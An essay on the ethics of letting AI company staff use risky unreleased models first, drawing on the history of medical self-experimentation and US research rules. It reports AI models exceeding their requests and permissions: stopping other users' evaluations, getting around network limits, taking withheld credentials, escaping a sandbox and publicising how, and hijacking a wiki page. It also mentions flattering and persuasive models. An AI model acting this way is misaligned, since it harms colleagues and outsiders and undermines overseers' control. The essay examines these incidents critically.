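# The ethics of exposing AI company staff first to risky AI systems

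## How AI companies expose their own staff first

AI companies usually let their employees work with a new model before anyone else. This practice, called staff exposure, ranges from an hour of hands-on checking to months of daily use. The term also covers employees who never use the model but are affected by it.

In early 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran into one of those effects after asking an unreleased version of Claude Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results on a shared server. The model stopped all similar evaluations on the system, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic described the episode in the model's system card, a published safety document. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents of this general kind during internal deployment, when only its own staff could use the model. It also admitted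 that it had not known how much risk these early versions carried when it first gave them to staff.

### From training to release

While a model is still in training, employees mostly read about what it does. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, had an older model summarise them, and gave the summaries to several researchers. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that made its task easier. A model can therefore access the internet before any employee has prompted it.

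Next, someone has to approve the model for staff use. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour hold, during which only a small group could use the model and a team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks. One check replayed a week of employees' real coding requests. Wide internal use began on 24 February, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, in the monitored work of ordinary staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence of alignment tests that can block internal use, a restricted first period, and then broader availability as a coding agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, and the monitoring system pages people who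 can stop the work.

In hands-on checks, a few experienced people talk with the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls these "vibe checks". Model designers spend significant time with each new version before launch, looking for problems that automated tests miss. Red-teaming needs similar skill, but the tester tries to make the system behave harmfully to find its faults. At Anthropic, security specialists pressed the early Mythos Preview to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it refused. Both companies also bring in outsiders for some red-teaming.

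Dogfooding, in which employees use their company's unreleased product in their ordinary work or life, involves far more people. Internal deployment is the company's decision that makes this possible. In January 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at public prices, and the research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Those figures count coding agents in general, not just unreleased ones, but they show how many hours of contact a new model gets once a company makes it available to its researchers.

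After staff, companies give a model to small groups of outsiders, such as pilot partners or a sample of ordinary users, and then to the public. These stages can overlap. Anthropic shared some early versions of Mythos Preview with outside pilot users as well as staff. Companies also hold some models back from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside both companies were debating whether to reserve future top models for internal use. Staff would then be the only people using the model directly, and no members of the public would later benefit from what they found. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

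### Investigator, test subject, user

One employee may hold three roles along this path. An investigator designs or runs a test to learn something. A test subject supplies data through their own reactions or conduct. An ordinary user wants to get work done. The security specialist trying to make a model steal its own weights is an investigator. An engineer who asks the same model to fix a bug is a user, and probably sees this as ordinary work.

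Engineers at AI companies can become test subjects without noticing. Anthropic used monitoring software to review employees' coding sessions, and the system card reports staff complaints, including that a model pushed past obstacles when it should have waited for a human. Most of this information is about the model. OpenAI went further and used an automated classifier to estimate how often its researchers' tasks succeeded and how often the researcher had to step in, a rate that describes the researchers as well as the software. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

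Universities know this problem from studies that researchers run on their own employees and students. Iowa State University's guide to such studies, *Vulnerable Populations -- Subordinates* (2022), calls it "role confusion". When research happens inside normal work, people may not realise that someone is tracking what they say and do. The guide recommends clearly separating voluntary research from the tasks the job requires, which is hard when the research instrument is also the tool everyone codes with.

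The roles matter because they differ in how much staff know and control. In self-experimentation, the investigator is also the subject, so the person taking the risk has chosen it and knows the plan. A red-teamer who designs their own attacks is in a fairly similar position. The engineer is not, because someone else chose the model, its permissions and when it arrived.

### Who can be harmed

The Belmont Report of 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, is the founding US statement of research ethics. It lists psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harms. Under its guidance, researchers should count risks to families and society as well as to the subject. For AI staff, it helps to sort the harms by who suffers them.

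One risk to testers is psychological harm, and the closest evidence comes from a public release. When OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, the company found that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Employees who talk for hours with a model like that before launch meet the same behaviour sooner. Red-teamers face a different strain because part of their job is to draw out content about violence or self-harm. Anthropic sets wellness standards in its contracts for outside crowd workers who do adversarial testing, which suggests that the company thinks such work can wear people down.

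A model may also change what someone believes without upsetting them. This harm is harder to detect, because a person who has been talked into something tends to regard the new belief as their own. Anthropic checks its models for attempts to push users toward particular views. Staff may also be persuaded of something about the model itself, which could distort the company's judgement of what the model can do, because that judgement draws on employees' impressions. Anthropic already describes such reports as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable", and a charming model could make them less reliable.

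Loss of privacy follows almost directly from the safeguards, because software that monitors every action a model takes for an employee also monitors the employee. Iowa State's guide notes that anonymity is difficult among people who know one another, since a few background details are often enough to identify someone. It adds that even ordinary information, such as political opinions or purchasing habits, can feel risky to share with a superior. An employee who tests the company's assistant in private life, asking it about an illness or a quarrel at home, may leave that conversation in the employer's logs.

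Colleagues bear some of the risk too. The people who lost their evaluations at Anthropic had not asked the model for anything. In other incidents, early versions of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory and obtained credentials for messaging services and source code that the company had deliberately withheld. Iowa State University also points out that in any workplace study, people who don't take part may have to cover for those who do.

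Outsiders are people affected by a system that they neither use nor test. During one test, a simulated user told Mythos Preview to escape a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models as well. It makes little difference to the people running a wiki whether an employee's request or an automated run started the agents.

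An employee can agree to risk distress, a change of mind or some loss of privacy, but that agreement does not cover their colleagues. Nobody at the company can agree on behalf of the wiki.

### What research ethics means by consent

Medicine and psychology have long exposed people to uncertain risks, and their terms apply reasonably well here. An institutional review board (IRB), also called an ethics committee, must approve a study on people before it starts. *What Patients Need to Know About Institutional Review Boards*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes boards of at least five members, including scientists, doctors and lay people. A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it keeps reviewing the study periodically, as the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials* explains. An IRB would ask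 about the employees, whereas the checks that Anthropic lists for its 24-hour hold concern the model's conduct.

An IRB's questions apply to research on human subjects. The US federal regulation known as the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as quoted in University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions*. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator gathers information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses (Stanford University's *Human Subject* gives the full text). A vibe check that finds a model's tone slightly off produces information about the model, but if the company measures whether an hour of conversation shifted the testers' opinions, it gathers information about the testers. They are then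 subjects in the ordinary sense, whether or not the Common Rule legally applies to the company.

An activity is not research just because it is new. The Belmont commission said this about untested medical procedures, and added that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. In dogfooding, fixing a bug with an unreleased model is work, but publishing a systematic analysis of how hundreds of such sessions went looks much more like research.

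Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, understanding what will happen and what the risks are, so a signed form is not enough by itself. HHS guidance divides the process into disclosing the relevant information, helping people understand it, and making sure they decide voluntarily. Before people take part, the investigator must tell them the study's purpose, length, procedures, and foreseeable risks and benefits; how far their records will stay confidential; whom to contact with questions or after an injury; and that they may refuse or leave at any time without penalty.

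Disclosing a new model's risks is difficult because the company may not know them either. Anthropic has said that it did not. The regulations partly address this problem. A board can require a statement that some risks are currently unforeseeable, and a promise to share significant new findings that might change someone's mind about continuing. Staff would then renew their consent as incidents come in.

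Consent can fail to be voluntary because of coercion or undue influence. Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to leave a person worse off if they refuse. The Belmont commission meant overt threats, while HHS guidance also includes implicit ones. That guidance predates the current version of the Common Rule but still reflects HHS's general thinking. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward, or through authority and social pressure. HHS gives the example of a psychology teacher who offers students extra credit for joining a study and no other way to earn it. Another of its examples is a student who joins because everyone else in the class has.

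HHS considers it coercion if employees lose a pay rise or time off for refusing to take part, and undue influence if taking part could win them a promotion. An AI company could do either unintentionally. A manager who marks down engineers for avoiding the new model has coerced them. If early access is a mark of status and everyone else on a team already has it, the last holdout faces pressure even if nobody makes a threat. HHS adds that the concern applies even if the effect on an employee's career is only perceived.

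### Why companies start with staff

AI companies give their staff new models first partly because it speeds up their work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that the gain in productivity had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark as evidence of how much a laboratory gains by using its best model before its customers do. Another reason is secrecy. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that internal use shelters a company from outside oversight and from competitors' view. Staff also know how the model is supposed to behave, so they can notice when it doesn't.

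Containment is a partly sound reason to expose staff first. A company can log what its own employees' agents do, cut off a server, or call everyone into a room. But a misbehaving model inside an AI company can also reach source code, credentials and the systems that train its successors. Apollo Research warns that internal systems may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Anthropic introduced its 24-hour hold out of concern about damage to its own infrastructure.

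The moral question depends on how far companies choose their own staff for convenience. The Belmont commission objected to choosing research subjects for "their easy availability" rather than for reasons related to the problem under study. Employees' expertise is such a reason. Speed and secrecy are weaker reasons, and employees offer both because they are already on the network, bound to confidentiality, and answerable to the people who want the model tested. But the commission was just as troubled by research that put the risks on poor hospital patients while private patients got most of the benefit, and it wanted less burdened groups to be asked first. Staff at a leading AI company are mostly well paid and well informed, and many stand to profit if the product succeeds, so by this standard they look like better people to ask than almost anyone outside. However, the job that gives them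 this knowledge and stake also makes it risky to refuse, or makes refusing feel risky.

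## Deciding whether staff should go first

In a 1969 essay on human experimentation, the philosopher Hans Jonas dealt mainly with studies that aren't meant to treat the participants. He worried that such a study turns a person into a sample for others to act on, and he thought people could escape this only by making the study's purpose their own. He therefore ranked possible subjects by how strongly they identify with the purpose, how well they understand it and how freely they decide. Researchers rank first because nobody has to convince them that the question matters, and a scientist who volunteers for their own experiment is both the person asking and the person agreeing.

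Jonas wanted recruiters to become more reluctant with each step down the order from researchers, even though people become easier to find. He knew this would slow medicine, but he accepted the delay because he saw medical progress as an optional goal and thought a society could survive reaching it late.

A company appeals to much the same idea when it points out that its own people used a new model first. But Jonas also wanted the "least captive" members of the community, meaning people over whom the recruiter has little hold, and an employer has a hold over everyone it pays. The strength of that hold varies, for example, between a chief scientist who has just decided that a model is ready for staff, a junior engineer whose team has switched to it, and an agency contractor on a four-month placement to red-team it.

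The chief scientist fits Jonas's description almost as well as a researcher in a laboratory. They chose the model, know how the company trained it, and can stay away from it without asking anyone. The junior engineer may believe in the company's mission just as strongly and understand coding agents well, but know little about how weeks of conversation could shift someone's opinions, and would have to answer to a manager for refusing. The contractor may understand misbehaving models better than the engineer does, having attacked a dozen of them, but has less reason to care about the company's purpose and can lose the work without an explanation. An announcement would call all three "staff", but only the chief scientist is near the top of Jonas's order. His rule is that the people who are easiest to recruit should come last, and at an AI company those include junior employees and contractors.

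The people Jonas ranked highest, those who identify most with the purpose of the research, are also the most likely to play down its danger. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) requires staff to get approval before they experiment on themselves, partly to protect them from unwarranted risks "in the excitement of generating new knowledge". The University of Houston also worries that a researcher's attachment to a new idea may outweigh concern for their own welfare.

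Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, are sceptical of a related objection, that the promise of scientific glory prevents people from making a real choice. They argue that someone can make a decision autonomously even if they gain a great deal from it. That seems right about consent, but people can agree wholeheartedly to a risk they have misjudged. A chief scientist's enthusiasm is a good reason to accept their offer, but it doesn't make their estimate of the risk reliable.

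### What 465 self-experiments can tell us

Allen Weisse's *Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research* (2012) comes closest to a census of self-experimentation. Weisse, a cardiologist, collected documented cases and set aside 49 from before 1800, leaving 465. A third of these came from the United States. Futterman reports that the results supported the experimenter's hypothesis in 89% of the 465. Pugh and colleagues note that Weisse identified eight scientists who died as a direct result of experimenting on themselves, often from infectious diseases.

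Some self-experiments were major successes. In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a German medical resident, pushed a catheter through a vein in his elbow into his heart, then took an X-ray to prove it. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and developed an inflamed stomach, which supported his theory that the bacterium causes ulcers. Both men later won Nobel Prizes, as did about ten other self-experimenters, according to the medical magazine Proto (2017).

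Eight deaths in 465 cases is 1.7%, but the actual risk of dying from a self-experiment is unknown because nobody knows how many uneventful ones were never written up. The Scientist's *Testing The Most Curious Subject* points out that a failed self-experiment can endanger an investigator's reputation and funding, which is a good reason not to report it. The 89% is probably too high for the same reason, and a result can support a hypothesis that later turns out to be false. Slow harm is also harder to count than sudden death. Walter James Dodd, an X-ray pioneer at Massachusetts General Hospital, suffered severe skin damage and intense pain from his work before he died in 1916, and no single exposure explains his injuries.

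The survey shows that going first has sometimes produced very valuable knowledge and has sometimes killed people, but a company can't use the survey to estimate the odds for its own staff. It also can't learn much from how many earlier models its employees used without apparent problems, unless it actively looked for problems.

### Who took the risk in Havana

In 1900 the US Army sent four doctors, led by Walter Reed, to Cuba to find the cause of yellow fever. When they decided to test the theory that mosquitoes spread it, Reed, James Carroll and Jesse Lazear agreed to experiment on themselves; the fourth doctor, Aristides Agramonte, was immune. In the words Hurley quotes, the doctors would "subject themselves to the same risk that necessity compelled them to impose on others". The National Museum of the United States Army credits Carroll with the account of this pledge.

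The pledge didn't last, according to the University of Virginia's *The U.S. Army Yellow Fever Commission in Cuba*. Reed returned to Washington for other work before the experiments began. Between 11 and 25 August, mosquitoes bit volunteers nine times and nobody fell ill. On 27 August Lazear put a mosquito on Carroll, who doubted the theory, and four days later he put one on William Dean, a private. Both developed yellow fever. Lazear then caught it too, almost certainly from an experiment he never described, and died on 25 September. His death shocked Reed, who was 49 and considerably older than either colleague. Reed decided not to let a mosquito bite him when he went back to Cuba in October.

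Reed's age was a sensible reason for not taking part, but it left his assistant, a younger colleague and a private soldier named Dean to take the risk that he had promised to share. Dean's case is the most relevant to an AI company. An army doctor asked a private to accept a mosquito bite, which is closer to a chief scientist asking a junior engineer to try a model than to Carroll volunteering for his own commission's experiment. The commission probably kept no formal record of consent for that first series of experiments, and the camp's commanding officer may not have known everything about them. When Reed published the results, he hid Dean's identity behind the letters "XY".

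For the next experiments, Reed built a quarantined station called Camp Lazear and did considerably better. He drew up contracts that are among the oldest surviving consent documents. Volunteers had to be at least 25. They would receive $100 in gold, and another $100 if they caught yellow fever, but would lose the money if they deserted. In the contracts, Reed also compared the danger of the experiment with the near-certainty of catching the disease in Cuba anyway, without expert care. An AI company could similarly tell its staff that everyone will be using the model in two months, and that during the staff trial someone is at least monitoring it. The argument is weaker for AI because the company itself decides whether to release the model.

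After four men fell ill within a week, several Spanish volunteers left the camp. Reed wrote that they "were exercising the soundest judgment". Another volunteer later refused to be bitten by mosquitoes that had been carrying the infection for 65 days, and the last of them died without feeding again. The bites and blood injections at the camp caused fourteen cases of yellow fever and no deaths.

These paid volunteers are the closest match for the contractor. They were outsiders with less stake in the science than the doctors, and the money may have mattered a great deal to them. But they knew what they were agreeing to and could leave, even if leaving cost them money. In that respect they were better protected than Dean, and a contractor with a clear written agreement may be better protected than an engineer whose exposure is part of the job.

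*The Yellow Fever Experiments in Havanna*, an unsigned medical editorial from 1901, did not object to infecting people mildly if this might make them immune. But it did not expect the profession at large to approve of the methods that the researchers had reportedly used on human beings. On this view, a person who takes a risk should stand to gain from it personally.

### The company that tested drugs on its own staff

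In the 1940s, pharmacologists at the Danish drug company Medicinalco routinely tested new drugs on themselves, as Hurley describes, and staff who took part could win small prizes. According to Wikipedia, the group called itself the "Death Battalion".

Its best-known discovery was an accident. Erik Jacobsen, who liked to try new drugs before giving them to patients, took some pills of disulfiram, a drug for intestinal worms, one night before a dinner party. Time reported that even a small glass of beer then made his face turn red and his heart pound, and he had trouble breathing. *From disulfiram to Antabuse* (Kragh, 2008) dates the Danish observation to 1945 and describes how it led, a few years later, to a profitable pill for treating alcoholism.

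Jacobsen's discovery is a good argument for dogfooding. He found the drug's reaction with alcohol by accident, because he took the drug during his ordinary life. A careful trial might have told its subjects not to drink. Staff who use a model for their own work and errands can also find effects they weren't looking for.

The custom is harder to defend as a way of getting consent. A prize may be too small for anyone to risk their health for, but the nickname and enthusiastic colleagues put more pressure on a new employee than the prize does.

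Factory workers had already discovered the effect. The rubber industry used disulfiram in manufacturing, and in 1937 a doctor at an American rubber factory reported that exposed workers reacted badly to alcohol. He suggested using the chemical to treat alcoholism, according to the same Wikipedia article. These workers also went first, but they hadn't volunteered, so they weren't experimenting on themselves. An engineer who arrives at work to find that the coding tool now runs on a different model is closer to the rubber workers than to Jacobsen.

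### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

Judges issued the Nuremberg Code in 1947, at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors, and it became a foundation of research ethics. Article 5 forbids experiments where there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". Taken literally, this exception could allow doctors to risk other people's lives as long as they risk their own.

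Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, argues that the exception was a product of the trial and has no good moral basis. The prosecution worried that the Nazi doctors would defend themselves by pointing to American military research, especially the yellow fever experiments, which had also knowingly risked lives. Two doctors working for the prosecution proposed wording to deal with this. Leo Alexander wanted to mention Reed's experiments by name, and Andrew Ivy wanted an exception for yellow fever experiments in which scientists served as subjects "along with non-scientific personnel".

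When cross-examined about the experiments, Ivy said he couldn't remember the details, but stressed that no government or army had ordered the American work. Annas observes that nothing in the testimony suggested that a researcher's willingness to take part could justify putting other people at risk of death. Reed was not a subject, although people commonly think he was.

Annas concludes that when research is life-threatening, the researcher's participation "adds nothing to the ethical analysis" of whether anyone should do it. The argument also applies to smaller risks. A model that is too dangerous to give to a junior engineer doesn't become safer for the engineer because the chief scientist is using it too. A contractor who has to read disturbing material all day isn't helped by knowing that an executive once read some of it.

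Annas sees no need for an ethics committee when people experiment only on themselves, which he regards as self-indulgence rather than research. But he writes that "no plural exists for self experimentation", and once several investigators serve as subjects, he wants a committee to check the risks, even if they seem minimal. His example is a study by three Danish doctors of whether the body can absorb alcohol through the feet. He thought it was reasonable for them to consider this safe, but that an institution could responsibly ask a committee to confirm it, because a slight change, such as pouring the drink into the eyes, could have made the study much riskier. By this standard, he would certainly want an independent check when an AI company gives a model to a whole department.

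### What an investigator's example is worth

Davis (2003), in *Self-Experimentation*, argues that an investigator's taking part in a study is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that other people may take part. It isn't necessary because ethics review and informed consent are better ways to decide, and it isn't sufficient because the investigator may accept more risk than other people would, or may not be medically typical. Davis would discourage self-experimentation except in some cases of unusual risk, and warns that junior investigators in a team may come under undue influence to volunteer.

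The case of the French immunologist Daniel Zagury shows why going first isn't sufficient. He felt that he couldn't give an experimental AIDS vaccine to anyone before trying it himself. Soon after injecting himself, he gave it to a small group of children in Zaire, the Daily Herald reported. Three adults who later received the product died. Authorities eventually dropped an investigation of Zagury, but the US National Institutes of Health restricted collaboration with him, and the vaccine never reached the market. Zagury could choose the risk for himself because he understood it, but injecting himself didn't give the children the same choice.

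If a chief scientist spends a week with a flattering model and comes away unmoved, that shows that one confident expert can tolerate it, but not whether a junior engineer should have to. A contractor doesn't need the chief scientist to go first either, and would benefit more from honest information about the risks, fair terms and an independent review.

Still, Davis's argument leaves out whether developers trust their own product. Weisse quotes the virologist Tom Rivers, who said that if anyone asked him to take an untried vaccine, he would ask, "Have you taken it?" and tell the person to go to hell if they said no. One person's dose would not have proved the vaccine safe, but it would have shown that the developer believed their own assurances. A consent form can't show that, and such evidence matters when a company knows far more about a model than the person it is asking to use it.

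Lawrence Altman wrote *Who Goes First?*, a history of self-experimentation. In a discussion that the Harvard Gazette (2004) covered, he asked why the investigator should not be one of the volunteers if nobody can measure an experiment's risk. The risks of new AI models are often hard to measure in this way. Companies can estimate how often a model does something wrong in a test, but they know much less about what months of daily conversation will do to a person.

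This kind of reassurance is worth something only if the person giving it bears the risk. According to Weisse, people once expected vaccine developers to inoculate their families and close colleagues as well as themselves. A chief scientist who shows confidence in a model by giving it to the entire team is doing much the same thing, and other people bear most of the risk.

Hanley, Bains and Church (2019) defend self-experimentation more broadly. They reviewed medical ethics from Hippocrates to modern rules for clinical trials and found no ethical barrier to it. When the subject is a true investigator, they argue, no other party needs protection. They also surveyed ethics committees, and about a third of those that replied did not require review of self-experiments. In a separate survey of members of three scientific academies, half of the respondents had experimented on themselves, and about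 a fifth had done a serious self-experiment. Most respondents considered self-experiments valuable, but they were more negative than positive about injected biological drugs, radiation and surgical implants.

The survey records the views of successful scientists on a practice that didn't end their careers. The argument matters more, and it is fairly convincing for a chief scientist testing a model alone. It does not extend to the junior engineer, and it only partly covers the contractor, because the company knows test results that the contractor has never seen.

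Meyer, who also defends self-experimenters, makes the same distinction. In a passage that BMJ quotes, she defends a researcher who had stung himself three times on each of 25 parts of his body without the approval his institution required. She thinks requiring advance review of every self-experimenter is paternalistic, but she accepts a neutral reviewer when the investigator knows more than the subject, or when the risks fall on people who may get little of the benefit. Both conditions hold for the engineer and the contractor.

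### The Halassy case and a case-by-case test

Pugh and colleagues reject both a ban on self-experiments and a blanket exemption from review. They treat the ethics of experimenting on oneself separately from the ethics of publishing the findings as research. A private person who risks only their own health has a strong claim to be left alone, but publication affects other people, who may rely on the result or copy the experiment. COPE, which advises journal editors, took a similar position when an author appealed over the handling of his self-experiments. It said he had a right to perform them but not to have the findings published.

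Their paper was prompted by the case of Beata Halassy, a virologist whose breast cancer had returned after a mastectomy and chemotherapy. She told her oncologist that she would inject the tumour with two viruses from her own laboratory, first a measles vaccine strain and then vesicular stomatitis virus. The oncologist agreed to monitor her. The tumour shrank significantly within two months, surgeons removed it, and she had been in remission for 45 months when the report on her case appeared. The ethics board had said it didn't need to review the report, because this was self-experimentation.

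Pugh and colleagues check whether a self-experimenter understood what they were doing, whether the risk was reasonable and whether anyone else could get hurt. To judge the risk, they ask how large the known danger was beforehand, whether the experimenter could have reduced it, whether more research could have clarified it first, and whether the likely benefit was worth it. Halassy does well on most of these criteria. She knew viruses, had few good alternatives and chose strains with a good safety record, although she used research-grade preparations where clinical-grade ones might have been safer. Live viruses can spread to people nearby, but these posed little danger. Pugh and colleagues conclude that publishing the report was justifiable.

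AI staff would often do worse, especially on the question about further research. Halassy could have lost her chance of treatment by waiting for more studies, but a company can usually release the same model to its staff a week later. If another few days of automated tests would show whether the model is likely to delete people's files or encourage a user's delusions, the company has little excuse for exposing a junior engineer to it first. The company might reply that a competitor will gain ground in the meantime. That would be a real loss, but the engineer didn't need the model as Halassy needed treatment, and Jonas's point that progress is optional applies at least as much to a product launch as to medicine.

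The benefits also differ between our three people. The chief scientist may gain knowledge, status and money from a successful release. The engineer gets some company shares and perhaps a better tool. The contractor gets paid for the hours. The same risk may therefore be reasonable for the chief scientist but a bad deal for the contractor.

Pugh and colleagues would leave private self-experimenters alone only if they work without institutional resources or help from others. Nobody testing an unreleased model at an AI company meets that condition, because the company provides the model, the computers and usually the reason for using it. Pugh and colleagues also want a more robust consent process when a self-experimenter belongs to a team, since colleagues can exert control over one another. So even the chief scientist can't rely completely on the argument that going first is nobody else's business.

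The distinction between performing an experiment and publishing it also applies to staff use. If a chief scientist tries a model out of curiosity and tells nobody, the only question is whether it was ethical to try it. Once the company cites a month of staff use as a reason to release the model, outsiders are relying on the result, so the company needs to show that the exposure was ethical and that the evidence was good enough, much as a scientist would for a journal.

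### When going first carries moral weight

A leader's decision to go first means most when they take the same risk they ask others to take. Reed's pledge failed this test. A chief scientist would also fail it by trying a model for an hour in a sealed environment, then giving engineers a version with access to their files and messages. The chief scientist should use the same version with the same permissions for a comparable time, and if there is a good reason they can't, they should say so before anyone else starts.

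Exposing staff should also be acceptable without the chief scientist's participation. Annas's argument suggests checking whether the risk to the engineer and the contractor would be reasonable if the chief scientist weren't involved. If it wouldn't be, the chief scientist's willingness to take part doesn't justify exposing them.

People sometimes go first because others have refused to take part or to give permission. Philip Kennedy, an Atlanta neurologist, had planned to put more of his electrodes into patients' brains, but the FDA withdrew its permission because he couldn't show that the implants were safe and sterile. In 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to implant them in his own brain. He woke up unable to speak or move, although he later recovered. "I realized most people wouldn't want to volunteer," he told Proto. Kennedy was perhaps entitled to take that risk with his own body. But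 if an AI company turns to its employees because outside testers or a reviewer refused a model, the employees' participation is not evidence that the refusal was wrong.

Going first can burden other people even when the experiment is mild. Sushrut Waikar, a kidney specialist in Boston, wanted to be the first subject in his own laboratory's study. He would receive a harmless contrast agent, drink a protein shake and give blood and urine samples. He hoped to find any awkward steps before more than two dozen volunteers went through them. Some of his team doubted that this was necessary or felt squeamish about performing procedures on a colleague, and Waikar withdrew in response.

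A chief scientist who tests a persuasive model may need someone to tell them that it has changed their judgement, and that person shouldn't be someone whose promotion they control. The chief scientist's example can also make it harder for junior engineers to refuse, because refusing may look like a lack of commitment. Going first should count in the company's favour only if engineers are still free to decline and contractors can stop without losing their contracts.

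Consent counts only for risks that stay with the people who gave it. A chief scientist can choose to spend a month talking to a model that may flatter them into bad decisions about their own life, but other people share the risk if the flattery could also affect the scientist's decision about whether to release the model.

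## Working out which rules and reviewers apply

US law rarely makes a private AI company seek the kind of committee review that Annas wanted for groups of self-experimenters. The Common Rule mostly covers research that the government conducts or pays for, while AI companies mostly expose their staff to risky systems during ordinary, privately funded work.

Anyone planning a staff exposure can find out where it stands by answering these questions in order:

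1. Is it a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge?
2. Does it gather information about the employees, or only about the model?
3. Does a federal agency conduct, fund or regulate it?
4. Does anyone intend to publish the results?

Calling a study dogfooding doesn't stop it from being research. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research includes testing and evaluation, and an activity can qualify even if it is part of a programme that isn't considered research. Whether it qualifies depends on what the company designed it to find out. An employee can become a human subject through intervention, which includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes. Quietly switching half a department to a more flattering model to see how people react would be an intervention.

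Most company studies fall outside the federal rules on human subjects because no federal agency is involved. HHS's *Lesson 1*, part of the department's training for researchers, explains that no comprehensive set of regulations protects subjects in studies without support from an agency that follows the Common Rule. A company's study may still be covered if a university partner brings a federal grant or if the company chooses to place its research under HHS oversight. The FDA also has its own rules, which can apply to a privately funded drug trial. Marshall University quotes the FDA's definition of research as any experiment that involves a "test article" and one or more people. A model that a company wants to sell as a medical device could be a test article, but a coding agent normally wouldn't be.

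Publishing a study doesn't by itself bring it under federal law, but it is good evidence of the study's purpose. Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual* counts findings as a contribution to generalisable knowledge if the researchers intend to share them, for example in a talk or a paper. This is a useful working test for universities, but it works poorly for a secretive company, which could learn a great deal about how models persuade people without publishing anything. Many universities also apply the Common Rule to all their research, whoever funds it, so a company that wants an academic co-author may need a review that the law doesn't require.

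### A product check, a persuasion trial and ordinary use

Suppose a dozen employees chat with a new model for an hour and report whether its tone has changed. Like other vibe checks, this probably isn't research on human subjects, so no IRB needs to review it. The Common Rule exempts taste tests and consumer acceptance studies of food, which are similar. But the food must be wholesome and free of additives, or contain only ingredients at levels that regulators consider safe. Nobody has established that a new model is safe in a comparable way, and a staff check is partly an attempt to find out whether it is.

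Suppose the company randomly assigns 200 employees either to discuss a tax policy with the model or to read a leaflet about it. It measures their opinions before the session, just afterwards and a month later, and plans to publish a paper. This is research, and the employees are its subjects. If the trial also measured whether the conversations made people anxious, it would fit the Common Rule's definition of a clinical trial. Yet if the company pays for the study and runs it alone, the Common Rule doesn't require an IRB to approve it. A psychology lecturer would need approval at many universities to run the same trial on students.

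If the study has federal funding, the company might look for an exemption. The most likely one covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. Participants must agree in advance. One conversation about tax might qualify, but a month with a flattering AI companion is not brief, and the researchers may want to measure its lasting effects. If the company hides that the model is trying to persuade people, the exemption applies only if participants have agreed beforehand to be misled about the study.

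The exemption also has a privacy condition. The investigator must either record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, be confident that disclosure wouldn't harm their job prospects or reputation, or ask an IRB for a limited review of privacy. Anonymity is hard among colleagues, and a manager might remember at promotion time how easily a model persuaded someone, so a limited review would usually be the safest choice.

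Ordinary internal use, such as making the new model everyone's default coding tool for two months, isn't research, because its purpose is to get code written. That could change if someone later studied the logs. The Common Rule protects identifiable private information, including records of behaviour where a person could reasonably expect that nobody was watching. An engineer who knows that the company logs every coding session can't expect that. Telling staff about monitoring is plainly right, but it may weaken their claim that the logs are private. An employee who asked the company's assistant about an illness has a stronger claim, because they gave the information for a particular purpose. Even then, researchers may be exempt if they record the data without identities, don't contact the people concerned and don't try to identify them.

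OpenAI's published figures on how often its researchers had to step in to help coding agents are close to this line. Without federal support, though, the company's duties would be much the same on either side of it.

The amount of review therefore has little to do with the amount of exposure. An hour's conversation in a joint study with a university may need a committee's approval, while two months of daily use needs none. Reviewing experiments but not ordinary work makes sense at a university, where the experiment is usually the unusual and risky part of someone's week, but at an AI company the ordinary work may be riskier. The Common Rule also leaves state, local and foreign protections in place, so a company with staff in several countries has to check employment and privacy law in each of them, whatever an IRB decides.

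### California's rules on internal use

The US law most directly concerned with internal deployment is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would not cover a company that trained an equally capable model below that computing threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions.

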